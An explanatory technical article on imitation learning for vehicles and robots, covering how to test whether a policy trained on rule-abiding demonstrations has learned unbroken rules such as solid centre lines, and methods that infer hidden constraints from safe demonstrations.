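# How to check whether a policy trained on careful demonstrations has learned the rules its demonstrators never broke

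## Why a clean record does not show that a rule was learned

Imitation learning trains a vehicle or a robot from recordings of a person, or sometimes a planning program, doing the task. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of observations and the demonstrator's actions in response. Training produces a program, called a policy, that maps what the machine observes, such as camera images or the positions of nearby cars, to what it does next. The method is attractive because good driving is much easier to record than to define.

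Suppose an engineer trains a policy on a year of recordings from careful drivers, none of whom ever crossed a solid centre line. The policy then drives for a month and never crosses one either. It may have learned that cars must not cross solid lines. Or it may have learned only to stay in its lane and to pull out around very slow vehicles when the opposite lane is empty. If the drivers met slow vehicles only on roads with dashed lines, these habits fit the recordings as well as the rule does. A policy that had learned only the habits would cross a solid line the first time it was stuck behind a tractor with nothing coming the other way.

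The solid-line rule is an unbroken rule, meaning that no demonstration in the training data violates it. The only evidence of such a rule in the data is that something never happens. Anyone who wants to put the car on public roads needs to know whether it has learned the rule or only the habits, and a month of clean driving doesn't show which.

### What the training loss covers

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, a driving benchmark, write the objective in its usual probabilistic form. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

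Σ log π(a | z)

where the sum runs over every recorded moment, a is the action the driver took, and z is what the policy observes at that moment. If the policy gives the driver's action a probability of 0.9, that moment costs it 0.11 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.9). A probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training adjusts the policy to make the total cost, the loss, as low as possible.

No term in this sum refers to a rule. At each recorded moment, the probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of the driver's action lowers the probability of everything else, including crossing the line. But braking half a second early also becomes less likely, and the loss does not distinguish an illegal action from one the driver merely didn't take. This is even clearer with a squared-error loss on the planned position, because a plan half a metre too far left, over the line, gets exactly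 the same loss as a plan half a metre too far right, on an empty shoulder.

The training loss is a sum over recorded moments, so it has no term for a moment the recordings don't contain. If nobody in the data ever drove behind a tractor where a solid line forbids overtaking, two policies that differ only in that scene have exactly the same loss. Each policy's behaviour there depends on how its network generalises from similar scenes. It may well generalise correctly, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does.

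Such scenes may not stay rare, because the policy's own mistakes lead into them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out the standard argument in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the chance that the policy errs in a situation of the kind the expert meets, and T the number of steps. If errors had no after-effects, the policy would make about Tε of them. But one error can carry it somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to err again, so the guaranteed limit on errors rises to about T²ε. A 100-second drive with ten decisions a second has T = 1,000. If ε is one in ten thousand, Tε is 0.1 errors per drive and T²ε is 100. The higher figure is a worst case, though errors do grow quadratically in some problems. The mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it runs is called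 covariate shift.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a milder result for demonstrators who at least occasionally visit every state the policy will reach. If the policy is never more than C times as likely as they are to be in any given state, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, with C as a multiplier. This condition fails when the policy breaks a rule the demonstrators never broke. If the policy crosses a line that the drivers never crossed, C is infinite, and no recording shows how to get back.

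In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, there are stable, well-behaved control problems on which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data. More elaborate policies, such as diffusion policies or policies that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth on those problems. Plain behaviour cloning can also avoid it if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Careful drivers provide little of that spread, at least in the direction of the line.

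Ross and colleagues' remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, is to let the policy drive, have the expert label the right action for the situations it got into, and retrain on all the data collected so far. This can bring the growth in errors back to roughly linear. It helps with the solid line only if the policy ends up in the tempting spot while an expert is available to label it.

This also limits what testers can learn from recordings. In an open-loop test, they score the policy's plan against what a driver did, and the plan does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes next, as on a road. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a yellow light that has learned to base its braking on whether it was braking a moment ago. This fault is often attributed to causal confusion (relying on something that accompanies the demonstrator's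 action without causing it). Its predictions on recordings are excellent because drivers who are braking usually keep braking. In closed loop, once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that coverage of the demonstrated states is insufficient by itself, so it recommends full-task runs alongside validation loss.

### Four reasons for an absence

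An act can be missing from a set of demonstrations because a rule forbade it. It can also be missing because it was never useful. For example, a driver who likes to cruise at 45 km/h gives no information about a limit of 50. The act may have been impossible, like crossing a solid line that has a concrete barrier on it, or somebody may have filtered it out before training.

Filtering demonstrations is common enough to take seriously. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) builds its demonstration sets by running trained agents and, in the standard version, leaving out every run that breaks the constraint. The resulting data contain no violations, no matter how often the agents broke the constraint.

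Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) formalize this problem in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, a psychological study of how people reason from samples. They define S(d) as 1 if observation d could have entered the sample and 0 if the selection process would have excluded it. A missing observation is evidence only where S(d) = 1. In their experiments, people saw a sample of small birds, all with a fictitious property called plaxium blood. Some were told that the researchers had collected only small birds. Others were told that the sample contained every kind of animal that had passed a screening test for plaxium blood. The second group was less willing to extend the property to other animals, and rightly, since large birds with plaxium blood could have appeared in their sample but didn't. In the driving case, if a filter deletes all clips with a line crossing, the cleaned data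 look the same whether the drivers crossed once a year or twice a day.

A demonstrator may never perform an act because it has no use for it, even though the policy will need it. Grislain and colleagues describe a policy that has to drive in fog after learning from a vehicle recorded in clear weather. The demonstrator could see far ahead and had no reason to slow down, so the recordings contain no slowing down, and the policy copies the speed without having the view. The researchers mitigated the failures by adding a simple penalty for collisions and for leaving the road, in effect stating the prohibition themselves instead of relying on demonstrations alone.

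The opposite mistake is to assume that anything the expert didn't do is forbidden. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that constraint inference algorithms, which estimate what is forbidden from demonstrations that avoid it, tend to make this mistake. They also point out that if two candidate constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them.

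### Drivers do cross solid lines

The drivers so far have been perfect, but real drivers aren't, so the first thing to check about a supposedly unbroken rule is whether anyone in the data breaks it. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, ran automatic checks on four datasets that researchers use to train driving models. The checks count the agents (tracked road users) whose outer tyre went over a solid line or whose speed exceeded 14 m/s (about 50 km/h).

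| Dataset | Agents | Over a solid line | Above 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft (training) | 40.9 million | 0.16% | 4.48% |
| nuPlan (training) | 12.9 million | 0.88% | 1.32% |
| nuPlan (validation) | 2.4 million | 1.76% | 0.84% |
| Argoverse 2 (training) | 8.1 million | 0.78% | 6.32% |
| DeepUrban | 0.9 million | 0.04% | 3.01% |

In the nuPlan training set, 0.88% is roughly 113,000 agents. The median distance over the line was 20 to 24 cm in the three datasets recorded from cars, so a typical case is a wheel drifting over the paint rather than a reckless overtake. Lyft also contains crossings of more than three metres, which Kurenkov and colleagues attribute to errors in the recorded size or heading of vehicles. The speed figure is even cruder because it applies one urban threshold everywhere.

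Even when a recorded violation is only sensor noise, it still affects training. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded track, so if a sensor error puts the car over the line, the policy is trained on a demonstration of crossing it. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering out such cases. That is sensible for training, but the resulting dataset is clean because of the filter.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) also found that vehicles in Waymo's public motion data often exceeded speed limits and followed too closely. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways into formal logic, checked them against recorded traffic and found that people broke them to varying extents. Liu and colleagues conclude that real driving logs can't be used to check whether a method has recovered drivers' constraints, because nobody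 knows exactly which constraints human drivers satisfy. They therefore generate artificial demonstrators with known constraints.

### Counting only the approaches that matter

If the audit and the policy's test record are both clean, the strength of the test record as evidence depends on how often the rule mattered in the tests. A situation is binding when obeying the rule changes the action because breaking it would serve the task better. For example, a solid line is binding for a car stuck behind a tractor with an empty lane alongside, since crossing the line would let the car pass. If the road ahead is open, the line isn't binding because the car has no reason to leave its lane.

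Suppose a policy approaches slower vehicles on solid-line roads 3,000 times and never crosses the line. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004), written for small drug trials in which no patient has a bad reaction, gives the exact upper limit on an event's true rate after n trials with no events as 1 − α^(1/n), where α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. For n = 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%, or one crossing per 1,000 approaches. Dividing 3 by n, known as the "rule of three", gives nearly the same result.

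But if only 20 of those approaches had a slow enough vehicle ahead and a clear enough opposite lane for overtaking, the other 2,980 would have been clean whether or not the policy had learned anything about solid lines. Applied to those 20 alone, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 14%.

A bad policy can go undetected because of the gap between the two figures. A policy that crosses the line in a tenth of all binding situations has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power 20) of passing this test without a violation. Its overall rate would be about two crossings in 3,000 approaches, which is below the 0.1% limit. If it then moves to a farming district where one approach in five is binding, it will cross the line about once every 50 approaches. Ordinary driving produces only 20 binding situations per 3,000 approaches, so the tester would need about 450,000 approaches to bring the limit for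 binding situations down to 0.1%. Even that many would be enough only if the trials were independent, and repeated passes through the same few junctions are not.

An alternative is to deliberately create situations where following the rule requires the car to act differently than it otherwise would. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) do this in simulation for 34 traffic signs in *TrafficSignBench*. They note that placing cars at random rarely tests the rule, because conflicting traffic may never appear, or the posted limit may already match the car's default speed. So they release a convoy just as the policy's car reaches a give-way sign, and they choose destinations whose shortest route uses the prohibited road.

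Eight standard planners then obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, averaged over the types of scenario. Where the prohibited road was the short cut, none succeeded in more than 1.1% of cases. These planners had no explicit access to the traffic rules, so their failure is not surprising. But CaRL, which had the highest conventional driving score of the eight, had the lowest score on this joint measure, which should worry anyone who relies on ordinary test scores. Smirnova and colleagues also observe that open-loop benchmarks can't reveal violations, because they don't execute the plan.

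The same logic applies to the demonstrations and can be put in Bayesian terms. Suppose there are ten equally attractive routes to a depot, a suspected rule closes two of them, and twenty demonstrations all avoid those two. A driver picks any given open route with probability 1/8 if the rule exists and 1/10 if it doesn't. Each demonstration is therefore 1.25 times as probable under the rule, and all twenty together favour the rule by 1.25 to the power 20, or about 87 to 1. Hayes and colleagues call this the size principle, meaning that a hypothesis that allows more possibilities has to give each of them less probability.

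If the two routes were so roundabout that drivers would take one or the other only once in a thousand trips even without a rule, each clean demonstration would favour the rule by a factor of 1/0.999, and all twenty together by about 1.02 to 1. It would take about 4,460 demonstrations to reach the 87 to 1 that twenty gave before. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) found that people likewise read more into an absence when it is less likely to be a coincidence.

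The 87 to 1 ratio has to be multiplied by the odds the rule had beforehand, and it applies only to a pair of routes named in advance. If drivers choose at random among the eight open routes, there is a 47% chance that twenty demonstrations miss at least one of them. A learner that forbids whatever it hasn't seen would then forbid a legal route. An analyst can work out these odds from the demonstrations, but behaviour cloning doesn't calculate them and only trains the policy to copy the twenty routes.

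### What it would take to say the policy has the rule

A usable definition has to be based on what the policy does. A policy has internalised a rule if, in binding situations outside the training data, its behaviour changes with the rule's condition but not with irrelevant details. A policy that has internalised the solid-line rule waits behind the tractor when the line is solid and overtakes when it is dashed, even on roads it never trained on, and changing the hedge or the tractor's colour doesn't affect what it does.

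A policy can obey a rule without having internalised it. For example, a policy that never leaves its lane for any reason will never cross a solid line, but the line has no influence on what it does. That is good enough for some purposes, but not if someone retrains the policy to overtake, because it may then cross solid lines.

Closed-loop behavioural tests in situations designed to make the rule binding put an upper bound on how often the policy breaks the rule there, but they don't identify why it behaves as it does. Testers also have to check that the policy still does its job, because it could avoid violations by keeping the car parked. Smirnova and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on runs by rule-abiding experts, and in 24.7% of its test episodes the new policy obeyed the sign but never reached the destination.

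A counterfactual test gives better evidence of why a policy complies. The tester runs the policy on two scenes that differ in one chosen respect and compares its behavior. Smirnova and colleagues ran the fine-tuned planner on 580 scenes twice, once normally and once with the signs' identities removed, so that each sign was only an unidentified object by the road. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. This is good evidence that the planner was using the signs and had not simply become more cautious, although some of the fall could have occurred because unidentified signs were unfamiliar to it. The test scenes also came from the same generator as the training scenes, on different maps, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of road.

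The one exception was the pedestrian crossing, where compliance stayed at 100% without the sign. Smirnova and colleagues attribute this to the road markings and the visible pedestrians, which give the policy a direct cue. Whether this result counts against the policy depends on the rule's condition. If the rule is to give way to people who are crossing, the sign is irrelevant, and the tester should have removed the pedestrian instead.

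A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact, such as whether the line is solid, from the policy's internal activations. If the probe fails, the policy may lack the information or may encode it in a form too complicated for a small classifier. If the probe succeeds, the policy has information that the rule requires, but it may still break the rule. For example, it could detect that a line is solid, perhaps because solid lines tend to come before bends where it needs to slow down, and still pull out around the tractor.

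## Recovering a hidden constraint from safe demonstrations

Behaviour cloning copies what demonstrators did without explaining why they did it. Constraint inference tries to explain their behaviour by combining the demonstrations with a description of what the demonstrators wanted, then looking for places where they passed up a chance to get more of it. If drivers who want to get home sit behind a tractor for two kilometres beside an empty lane, something other than the traffic is probably stopping them from overtaking. Researchers have worked out what analysts can infer from the actions demonstrators never take, and what they have to assume first.

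### Cheaper routes that nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the demonstrator reaches a goal while keeping some quantity, such as distance, time or fuel, as low as the rules allow. The analyst knows the formula for that quantity and the dynamics, meaning how the vehicle responds to its controls, but not which states are off limits. If the vehicle could have followed another trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) from the same start to the same goal with a lower value of that quantity, that trajectory must break the hidden rule somewhere. Otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

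The algorithm collects such trajectories by random sampling. It takes a valid trajectory, shifts it by a random amount in a random direction, checks that the vehicle could drive the result and that it still scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective, and repeats. It then divides the space into cells and labels each one 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). Every cell on a demonstration must be 0, and every sampled trajectory must contain at least one 1. An integer programming solver, which handles problems with whole-number unknowns, looks for assignments that meet these conditions. To test whether a cell must be unsafe, the algorithm sets it to 0 and runs the solver again. If no assignment works, the cell must be a 1.

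A three-by-three grid shows how this works. The demonstrator starts in the middle cell of the left column and has to reach the goal, the middle cell of the right column, in as few moves as possible. Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right. The straight route through the centre cell takes two moves, but the demonstrator goes up, right, right and down, which takes four. Only the straight route is shorter, and the centre is its only cell besides the start and the goal, which are known to be safe. This one demonstration is therefore enough to infer that the centre is off limits.

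If three cells lie between the start and the goal, the straight route crosses all three, so the same argument shows only that at least one of them is off limits, not which. Chou and colleagues address this by keeping most of the demonstration fixed and varying only a small part of it, so that a shorter variant touches as few new cells as possible.

They tested how much the declined routes help identify the unsafe region, using a five-by-five grid where that region is U-shaped. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe regions. The table shows how many remain after demonstrations.

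| Demonstrations | Using only the cells visited | Also using cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not help tell the last three apart, because those three differ only in two cells, and no task on this grid has a better route that passes through just one of the two.

Chou and colleagues also prove that if the vehicle moves at most Δx per step, the method can prove states unsafe only within Δx of the edge of the unsafe region. If the region is a lake, for example, a trajectory can't reach the middle without first crossing water near the shore, and that water is enough to explain why no demonstrator took it. The method may not be able to prove even the whole edge unsafe, because where the edge runs straight for a long way, no shortcut touches only a single point of it.

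### Putting probabilities on the routes

Treating every declined shortcut as proof is too strict for real people, who take slightly longer routes all the time. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the strict rule with a probability. They use the maximum-entropy model, in which better trajectories are exponentially more likely. The model fits the demonstrators' observed behaviour and, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) puts the idea, is otherwise as random as possible. If C is a candidate constraint, the probability of a trajectory ξ that obeys C is

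P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

and a trajectory that violates C has probability zero. R is the reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. The number β describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to the best option. Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory that C allows, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is the product of the N probabilities. Each numerator is the same for every constraint that permits the demonstrations, so the likelihood is highest when Z(C) is smallest. The best candidate is therefore the constraint that rules out the routes people would otherwise have taken most often, while still permitting every route they did take.

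On the three-by-three grid, nine routes run from start to goal without visiting a cell twice. One takes two moves, six take four and two take six. With β = 1 and a reward of −1 per move, Z is 0.250 if the centre is open and 0.037 if it is closed, because closing it leaves only the routes along the top and bottom rows. A demonstrator takes the top route with probability 7% if the centre is open and 50% if it is closed, and the same is true of the bottom route. Each demonstration of either route is therefore 6.8 times as probable if the centre is closed, and a set of two along the top and two along the bottom is about 2,200 times as probable. The calculation is the same as for the depot in the previous section, except that these routes differ in quality.

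The same formula can yield rules the demonstrators weren't following. Suppose all four demonstrators happened to go over the top. Banning the bottom-middle cell as well as the centre would leave only one legal route. That doubles the probability of each demonstration, so the four together favour the extra ban by 16 to 1. Scobee and Sastry point out that if every combination of states and actions is a possible constraint, the best-fitting set always bans everything the demonstrators didn't do. Their algorithm therefore adds one simple constraint at a time, choosing whichever removes the most remaining probability, and stops when the next would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related option, which is to penalise the size of the constraint set.

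Scobee and Sastry tried the method on demonstrations from 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. It found the obstacle, along with three constraints that did not exist. A looser stopping rule would have identified more of the obstacle's area and probably added more false constraints. On a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom-right corner, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban.

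Later work extends the approach beyond small grids. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, and its successors use a neural network to score how permissible each state and action is. Training alternates between updating a policy to seek reward under the current constraint and updating the constraint network to distinguish that policy's behaviour from the demonstrations.

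### Why the reward has to be known

In the grid example, the analyst knew that demonstrators wanted to make few moves. Suppose instead that nothing is off limits, but the centre cell is muddy and demonstrators dislike mud. If crossing it is worse than making two extra moves, a perfect optimiser will always go around, just as it would if the cell were banned. Many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations equally well, so the constraint is not identifiable (the data cannot single it out) until something fixes the reward. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason the field generally assumes a known reward.

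The difference between a penalty and a constraint matters once the task changes. An ambulance driver in a hurry should cross mud but still not drive through a wall. A policy that has learned only a large penalty for hitting the wall may drive through it if the reward for arriving is large enough.

Assuming the wrong reward also leads to confident errors. Suppose demonstrators treat crossing the mud as equivalent to three extra moves, and β is still 1. Then 78% of them go around it, and four in a row do so 36% of the time. An analyst who counts only moves would treat those four demonstrations as evidence of about 2,200 to 1 for a ban that does not exist.

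Scobee and Sastry avoided part of this problem by first recording people crossing the same floor without the obstacle and estimating the reward from those walks. They could then attribute the change in people's routes to the obstacle. This method requires observing the task without the rule. For the rule against crossing solid lines, nobody has recordings of the same drivers on the same roads before the lines were painted.

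### Driving straight after watching only turns

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), a method that infers constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. It describes each demonstrator by the average totals of chosen features, such as time spent too close to other cars. The method assumes that every hidden constraint is a limit on some weighted sum of these totals. If two drivers both stay under such a limit, any weighted average of their totals does too.

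Suppose drivers who turn left at a junction spend on average 2 seconds above some speed and 6 seconds close to another car, while drivers who turn right spend 6 seconds above that speed and 2 seconds close to another car. A policy that averages 4 seconds of each must be safe, whichever way it turns, because its totals are halfway between two sets of safe totals. CoCoRL draws the smallest convex shape around all the demonstrators' totals and searches inside it for the policy that does best on the new task. The method requires demonstrators who are safe, but not ones who are good at their tasks.

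Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way junction. The demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the new task rewarded going straight. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL produced policies that drove straight, scored well and kept within the constraints. They compared it with an idealised form of imitation that stores the exact policies behind the demonstrations and picks whichever scores best on the new task. This did much worse because every stored policy turned. When they replaced the defensive drivers around the car with aggressive ones, the stored policies also became unsafe, while CoCoRL's remained safe. A real cloned network might generalise better than a stored list of policies, so the comparison shows what copying alone can do, not how well modern imitation learning performs.

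CoCoRL's safety record includes some runs in which the search found no acceptable policy and the system fell back on a controller that kept the car waiting in front of the junction.

If time spent over solid lines is one of the features and no demonstrator ever crossed a solid line, every demonstrator's total for that feature is zero, and so is any average of those totals. CoCoRL will then accept only policies that never cross. It treats any other feature that is zero throughout the data the same way, even if the behaviour is legal and the demonstrators merely had no use for it. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. Users can choose any policy within this set without knowing which behaviours the demonstrators avoided because of a rule, but someone still has to identify solid lines as a relevant feature.

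Inferring a reward from the demonstrations isn't enough, because the reward may not capture the rule. Suppose a driver may use a fast private road on at most half of all days, on average, and tosses a coin each morning to decide. An unconstrained reward makes the coin toss optimal only if both roads are equally good. Using the private road every day is then also optimal, even though it breaks the limit. In the junction tests, policies trained on inferred rewards mostly avoided crashes, which also reduced their reward, but ignored speed limits and following distances, where obeying the rule conflicted with the reward.

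### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with a known reward and excellent demonstrators, the recovered constraint may not be the rule the demonstrators had in mind. For example, a lorry approaching a wall at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop if it can brake at 4 m/s². A careful driver will never be 40 metres from the wall at that speed, although the lorry hasn't hit the wall yet at that distance. The demonstrations therefore contain neither that state nor a collision.

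*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves this. The failure set contains the states where the vehicle has already hit something, and the backward reachable tube contains every state from which it can no longer avoid a collision. An optimal demonstrator who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the tube, because entering the tube leads to failure. We therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two the demonstrator was avoiding.

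Their proof concerns a procedure that Kim and colleagues developed for learning from several tasks at once, and that *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also uses. The procedure trains a policy to collect reward, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. States that only the learner visits count as forbidden. With exact optimisation and enough randomness in both policies, the learner starts out visiting every state, while the expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it, so the classifier marks exactly the tube. This is much more than the thin edge that Chou and colleagues recover, but only because the theorem assumes that demonstrators visit every safe state, so any state they don't visit must be forbidden.

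Qadri and colleagues checked the result with two simulated cars steering around a circular obstacle, one of which could turn and change speed about twice as hard as the other. They computed each car's true tube numerically and learned a constraint from about 200 tasks per car. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car's constraint was visibly larger. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle, which may be why earlier researchers, who mostly studied agile systems, didn't notice the difference between the tube and the obstacle.

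This matters when an engineer moves a learned constraint to another robot. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it uses the lorry's constraint, it will unnecessarily stay out of the range between 25 and 50 metres. If the lorry uses the car's constraint, its ban starts at 25 metres. Qadri and colleagues show that this does no harm if the lorry's planner looks ahead using the lorry's own dynamics, since it will brake at 50 metres to avoid ever reaching 25. A filter that checks only the current state would react much too late.

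They also argue that a sluggish robot becomes too cautious if it inherits a constraint from a moderately agile one. That doesn't seem right if the more agile robot can do everything the sluggish one can. Any state that traps the more agile robot then traps the sluggish one too, so the sluggish robot should avoid it anyway.

To recover the underlying rule, they suggest learning constraints from several vehicles with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every vehicle avoids. They haven't yet tested this.

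### Generating violations that nobody recorded

Most of the neural methods need examples of behaviour that may break the rule, either from a simulator or from a dataset that already contains violations. This is a problem if careful demonstrations were used to avoid collecting unsafe ones. A newer method, Counterfactual KKT, generates its violations inside a learned model. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes how the method learns the dynamics and the constraint from the expert demonstrations and the reward.

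The method first trains a network f̂ to predict the next state from the current state and action, using only the experts' transitions. A second network, c, represents the constraint, and its output should be positive where something is forbidden and zero or negative elsewhere.

The optimality part uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a well-behaved constrained problem. A ball that comes to rest halfway down a slope must be leaning on something, and the something must push back exactly as hard as the slope pushes forward. In the same way, if an expert stops short of a better reward, the constraint must balance the pull of the reward at that point. For a transition from state x to state x′ under action u, Zhang and colleagues write

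L = −r(x, u) + λc(x, u) + ν·(f̂(x, u) − x′)

where r is the reward, λ is the strength of the constraint's push and ν accounts for the dynamics. The training loss penalises any imbalance, measured by the gradient of L with respect to x and u. It also penalises labelling an expert's transition as a violation, and letting a constraint push where the expert isn't touching it. A final term keeps c close to zero on the experts' data, because otherwise the network could place every demonstration deep inside a huge safe region.

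All of this happens at states the experts visited, so it gives little information about anywhere else. The counterfactual part fills the gap. The algorithm takes a stretch of 24 expert steps, makes 64 copies with random changes to the actions, and uses f̂ to predict where each would lead. It adds up the reward along the way plus an estimate V of the reward still to come from the final state, and compares this with the expert's own actions rolled out in the same model. With γ as a discount that makes later rewards count less, the score of each sequence is

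J = Σ γʰ r(xₕ, uₕ) + γ²⁴ V(x₂₄)

where h runs from 0 to 23. If the altered sequence scores higher than the expert's, the algorithm treats it as a synthetic violation and trains c to be positive on average along it. The estimate V matters because a sequence can gain a little for 24 steps and end up somewhere bad.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this selection rule is correct if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics and V are exact. If a higher-scoring sequence broke no rule, the expert could have followed it, continued safely from there, and earned more than the best possible legal reward, which is impossible. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the selected sequences against the true constraints, which the algorithm never saw. Across five simulated walking and running robots, 92% to 100% of the selected sequences contained a violation.

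The robots had hidden limits on speed, joint movement or position. The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns from the experts' data and 200,000 additional transitions that may contain violations. The table shows the average number of steps that broke a limit during a 1,000-step run.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
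| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The reduction ranges from 35% to 97%, although results for the half-cheetah and the walker varied widely between training runs. The new method also earned more reward on the ant with limited joint speeds and on the hopper, but gave up some reward for safety in the other three tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not use the additional transitions to learn the constraint, but they did train the final policies on them, after removing those that the learned constraint classified as unsafe.

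In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted unsafe region and the true one averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. Overlap is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The share of steps spent in the true unsafe region fell in every maze, for example from 17% to 4% in one with a single obstacle. IQ-Learn, an imitation method that doesn't infer an explicit constraint, spent only 0.1% of its steps in the unsafe region in one maze, but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points.

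The constraint network has to be trained on both the synthetic violations and the optimality conditions. It ranked safe and unsafe states fairly well when trained only on the synthetic violations, but it rejected every transition in the test data, and the resulting policies barely performed their tasks. The network was usually too permissive when trained only on the optimality conditions.

The method still needs a known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward formula with a network trained on true reward values, violations by the ant with limited joint speeds rose from 15 steps to 89. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well reduced this only to 67. The method also relies on f̂ being right about places the experts never went, where it has no data.

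### When demonstrators fall short of the optimum

All of these methods, apart from CoCoRL's safety guarantee, treat a declined opportunity as evidence of a constraint. This works only if demonstrators usually take the opportunities they are allowed. The expert in Zhang and colleagues' mazes did so because it was a shortest-path planner. But a driver who stays behind a tractor may be early for an appointment or dislike overtaking, even where overtaking is allowed.

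An analyst can allow for imperfect demonstrators by requiring a larger missed gain before inferring a rule. Chou and colleagues consider demonstrators whose cost is at most a fraction δ above the optimum, and count a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. If a trip took 10 minutes and δ is 0.2, the alternative has to take less than 8 minutes 20 seconds. Passing up an illegal overtake that would have saved one minute is therefore not proof of a rule against it. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, use a similar margin, which they describe as the user's confidence in the expert. A larger margin makes the analyst less likely to mistake habits for rules, but more likely to miss real rules.

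Chou and colleagues also tested the method on people driving in a simulator, who had to steer around a box and between trees. They treated any route more than 10% better than the human's on the objective as certainly unsafe, and gave routes with smaller improvements proportionally lower probabilities of being unsafe. The method recovered the obstacle roughly, with the largest error of any of their experiments.

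Demonstrators may also break the rule. In Scobee and Sastry's method, a single violation rules out the constraint, because the demonstration containing it would have probability zero under that constraint. In the nuPlan data, nearly one road user in a hundred put a tyre over a solid line, so the method could never infer the solid-line rule unless the data were filtered first. Softer versions tolerate some violations. Liu and colleagues mixed violating runs into their demonstrations at 20%, 50% and 80%, and found that the learned policies broke the constraint more often as the share rose. A neural version of the maximum-entropy method held up best, but it too deteriorated sharply at 80%.

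Even an otherwise excellent demonstrator may be unable to take the best route. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies experts who reach the goal by inefficient routes because they control the robot through a limited interface. Their data look as though something forbids the efficient routes, but the interface just can't express them. Peng and Billard also explicitly assume that every safe state is equally likely to appear in the demonstrations, which is false for states that are safe but rarely useful.

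Different demonstrations might fix these problems, though more of the same won't. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes an algorithm that repeatedly estimates the constraint and then requests the demonstrations that would be most informative about it. For the solid line, an analyst would request demonstrations from drivers who are in a hurry and stuck behind a tractor, on roads with dashed lines and on roads with solid ones. If they overtake on dashed lines and wait on solid ones, a preference for driving slowly no longer explains why they wait.

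### Why an inferred constraint does not describe a cloned policy

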